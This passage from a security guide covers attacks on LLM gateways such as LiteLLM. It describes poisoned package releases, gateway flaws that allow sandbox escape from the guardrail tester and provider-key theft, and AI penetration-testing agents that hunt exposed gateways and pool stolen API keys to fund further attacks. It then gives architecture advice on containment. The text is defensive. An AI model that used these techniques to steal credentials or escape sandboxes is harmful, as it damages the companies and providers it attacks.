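2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the platform. There they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave them control of all its repositories.
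3. They ran automated jobs that leaked similar tokens from two engineers.
4. On 21 October they used one token to start the release of version 1.107.0 and another to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that required approval from an account locked to one device.

The malware again ran every time Python started. It also queried the gateway's database for stored provider credentials, according to Wiz. Less than five hours after the release, the attacker was checking which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access.

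| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Served the malware for about 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Known reach | Data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | About 49,000 downloads |

According to the security firm Socket, LiteLLM is normally downloaded 23 million times a week. At that average rate, there would have been about 237,000 downloads while the October release was on PyPI, so only about a fifth of them were of the malicious version. Most of the rest presumably came from projects that had pinned an earlier version.

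### Flaws in the gateway's own code

Attackers can also exploit a flaw in the gateway, without needing a poisoned release. CVE-2026-40217 lets code escape from the sandbox where LiteLLM tests custom guardrails, which are Python checks that an administrator writes to run on prompts or replies. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the test function on its decoy servers between 15 April and 24 May 2026. Each request contained a guess at the master key, so a long random key would have stopped these attempts even on an unpatched gateway, but a short key or a sample value copied from a tutorial might not have.

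In one of the LLMjacking cases that Google described in November, the intruder got administrator credentials through a flaw in a model gateway. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which lets them run commands on the server.

Check Point found two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that any user with an account could exploit. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that CVE-2026-35029 gave even read-only users access to administrative functions, which they could use to replace the administrator's login and make the gateway run external code. CVE-2026-59823 let a user make the gateway send a request containing the real provider key to the attacker's server.

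This second flaw defeats the purpose of virtual keys, because anyone with a limited key could exchange it for an unlimited one. Its severity score is only 5.3 out of 10.

### AI agents that hunt for gateways

Artex is an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator names a target and a goal. One AI agent splits the goal into tasks, and others run hacking tools and interpret the results. Criminals and spies have also used it to attack systems without permission.

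Amazon captured records from Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Some of its decoy servers imitated services that give access to language models. The agents included their working memory in requests to these servers, so Amazon could read their instructions and findings. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the largest campaign in those records. The agents searched for AI applications open to the internet, extracted their API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls in the next search. The operators told the agents to prefer companies' production sites to personal projects and to grade each credential by what it could reach.

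Attackers prioritized gateways because one break-in could yield keys for several providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists LiteLLM, One API, New API, Veloera and Sub2API among the targets. The attackers' agents tried default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known flaws.

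The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon stresses that the agents didn't necessarily breach all of them. It couldn't verify every result, and an AI agent's report of its own success is weak evidence. Amazon attributes the activity with moderate confidence to groups linked to China.

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Artex users mostly choose cheap Chinese models, so the proceeds of one stolen key can pay for a lot of hunting. The tool's developer took the original code offline on 8 October, but copies still circulate. The FBI says that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

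Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls these machine-speed intrusions a new paradigm. Amazon puts more weight on how familiar the weaknesses were, which is more useful to an operator. Default passwords and open configuration files are easy to fix, but there is less time to fix them. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports on a year of data from Amazon's decoys, in which attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time between switching on a new decoy and the first such attempt fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the shortest was 87 seconds. A team that opens a half-configured gateway to the internet for an afternoon should expect an attack in that time.

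Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026) also warns that tools like Artex make attacks on exposed systems more effective. Columbus Post reports that in one case Cloudflare investigated, attackers used a compromised build system to get a token for a customer's whole account, with no address restrictions or rate limits. They sent about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any succeeded. They also created small programs on Cloudflare's network and tried to keep their access. A list of allowed addresses would have made the token useless from the attackers' own machines, and a limit of ten copies an hour would have blocked about 390 of the requests.

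### Where to put a gateway

Like the model server, the support company's gateway belongs in its own zone with deny rules on both sides. Only the company's applications can connect to it, and no public address leads to it. Staff who work from home reach it through the company's managed devices.

The gateway may send traffic only to the approved providers' API addresses, its database and the service that stores its secrets. With this rule, an attacker gains nothing from CVE-2026-59823, because the gateway can't connect to the attacker's server. As in the Claude Cowork case, the outgoing proxy should also reject credentials that don't belong to the company.

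Applications need only the paths that run models. A reverse proxy in front of the gateway can forward requests to those paths and refuse everything else, including the guardrail tester and the functions that change settings. Administrators use a separate address that only the administration zone can reach. This setup would have blocked the requests that Zenity Labs recorded, and it should also stop an application's key from reaching the administrative functions in CVE-2026-35029. Check Point advises operators to test that limited accounts are limited, which they can do by trying an administrative request with an ordinary virtual key.

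The gateway's environment variables and database are poor places to store provider keys because the attackers in these cases searched both. An external secrets manager keeps the keys out of database backups, records each time a program reads one, and lets staff rotate them in one place. The manager doesn't stop an intruder inside the gateway, who can request the keys with the gateway's identity.

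Workload identity federation is better where the provider supports it, although an intruder inside the gateway can still get tokens for every service account the gateway is allowed to use. In either case, the company should give each agent its own project or workspace at the provider, with its own cap that still applies if the gateway's budgets fail.

Gateway logs need the same care as keys. LiteLLM found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, so a gateway that records full responses may unintentionally store working credentials. For most purposes, logging the caller, model, time and token counts is enough.

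To guard against poisoned releases, the company pins every package to an exact version and records its hash, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. LiteLLM published such hashes in its *Security Update* (2026) for the versions it had audited after the March attack. The tools that build and scan the software should be pinned too, since that attack began with an unpinned scanner. The attack did not affect the official Docker image because its dependencies were pinned, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, which reproduces LiteLLM's notice.

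Container images need a fixed digest, which is a hash of the image's contents. A publisher can move a tag such as "latest" to another image, and in October both "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malware. The malicious image's build record named its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with one more hyphen than the real repository's name, so an automatic comparison of the names would have rejected the image.

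A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so a company that recorded the hash of 1.107.0 on the morning of its release would have installed the malware every time. Waiting a few days before adopting a new version would have avoided both attacks, but it also delays security fixes. LiteLLM released 1.83.0 on 30 March as the clean version after the attack. An operator who stayed on that version would have kept both of Check Point's flaws, which were fixed in 1.83.9, and CVE-2026-40217, which was fixed in 1.83.10. The waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which a member of staff reviews first.

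Each environment also needs its own gateway. The October attack began on an experimental platform that held a token with full control of LiteLLM's production code. If the support company's testing gateway holds only testing credentials with a $200 cap, an intruder there can't reach the production agents' models or data.

### Central gateway, separate proxies or neither

A company that uses hosted models can run a central gateway, put a credential-injecting proxy beside each agent, or let each agent get its own tokens from the provider through federation. The table shows how far damage spreads in each design.

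| What the attacker compromises | Central gateway | Proxy for each agent | Direct federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's runtime | That agent's virtual key, within its limits | Requests through that agent's proxy | That agent's token, which also works elsewhere until it expires |
| The gateway or one proxy | Every provider credential and every prompt | One agent's credential and prompts | No such component |
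| A release of the gateway or proxy software | Every provider credential | Every credential, if all proxies install the same release | Nothing, unless an agent installs the package |
| An administrator's account | All virtual keys and limits, and often the provider keys | The settings of every proxy | The federation rules at the provider |

Running separate proxies contains a break-in at one of them, but it doesn't contain a poisoned release, because 40 copies of the same package all run the same malware. Updating one proxy a few days before the others gives staff a chance to notice the malware before it reaches the rest. Proxies built from established software such as Envoy need far less code than a gateway that supports 140 providers.

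The same idea works for cloud credentials. In *AWS Security Digest #260*, zabuqasem describes a proxy that gives agents fake AWS keys, checks each request and signs it again with the real key. Another design keeps short-lived AWS credentials in a local broker's memory instead of in variables or files. The digest also covers experiments in which AI agents went from one leaked AWS key to stolen files in about a minute, too fast for staff to respond.

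For a small team with a few agents and one or two providers, direct federation is the best choice because the team has no gateway to patch and the provider enforces the scopes and caps. An agent that can run code should still have a proxy on its outgoing traffic. If one provider doesn't support federation, the team can keep that provider's key in the proxy.

The decision is harder for a large organisation. If it has 40 agents, each running in three environments and using three providers, direct federation needs 360 rules. With one gateway per environment, the organisation could instead manage nine provider credentials and 120 virtual keys, and see all its spending in one place. Without a gateway, teams that find federation slow to set up may buy their own keys without anyone else knowing.

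This convenience increases the potential loss if an intruder compromises a gateway. If each production agent may spend $1,250 a month, an intruder in the only production gateway can spend up to $50,000. With five production gateways of eight agents each, an intruder in one gateway can spend up to $10,000, provided that each gateway has its own provider credentials with matching caps. That raises the number of provider credentials from nine to 21, but they are still far easier to manage than 360 rules. Dividing the agents by department, with the most sensitive ones on their own gateway or on separate proxies, also limits which prompts an intruder can read.

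Whichever design it chooses, the organisation needs a current list of every credential that each gateway or proxy can use, and staff should practise revoking them all. LiteLLM's team had already flagged its leaked master key for revocation in May. Because flagging a key does not disable it, the exercise should end with a test request using each revoked credential, to confirm that the provider or gateway refuses it.
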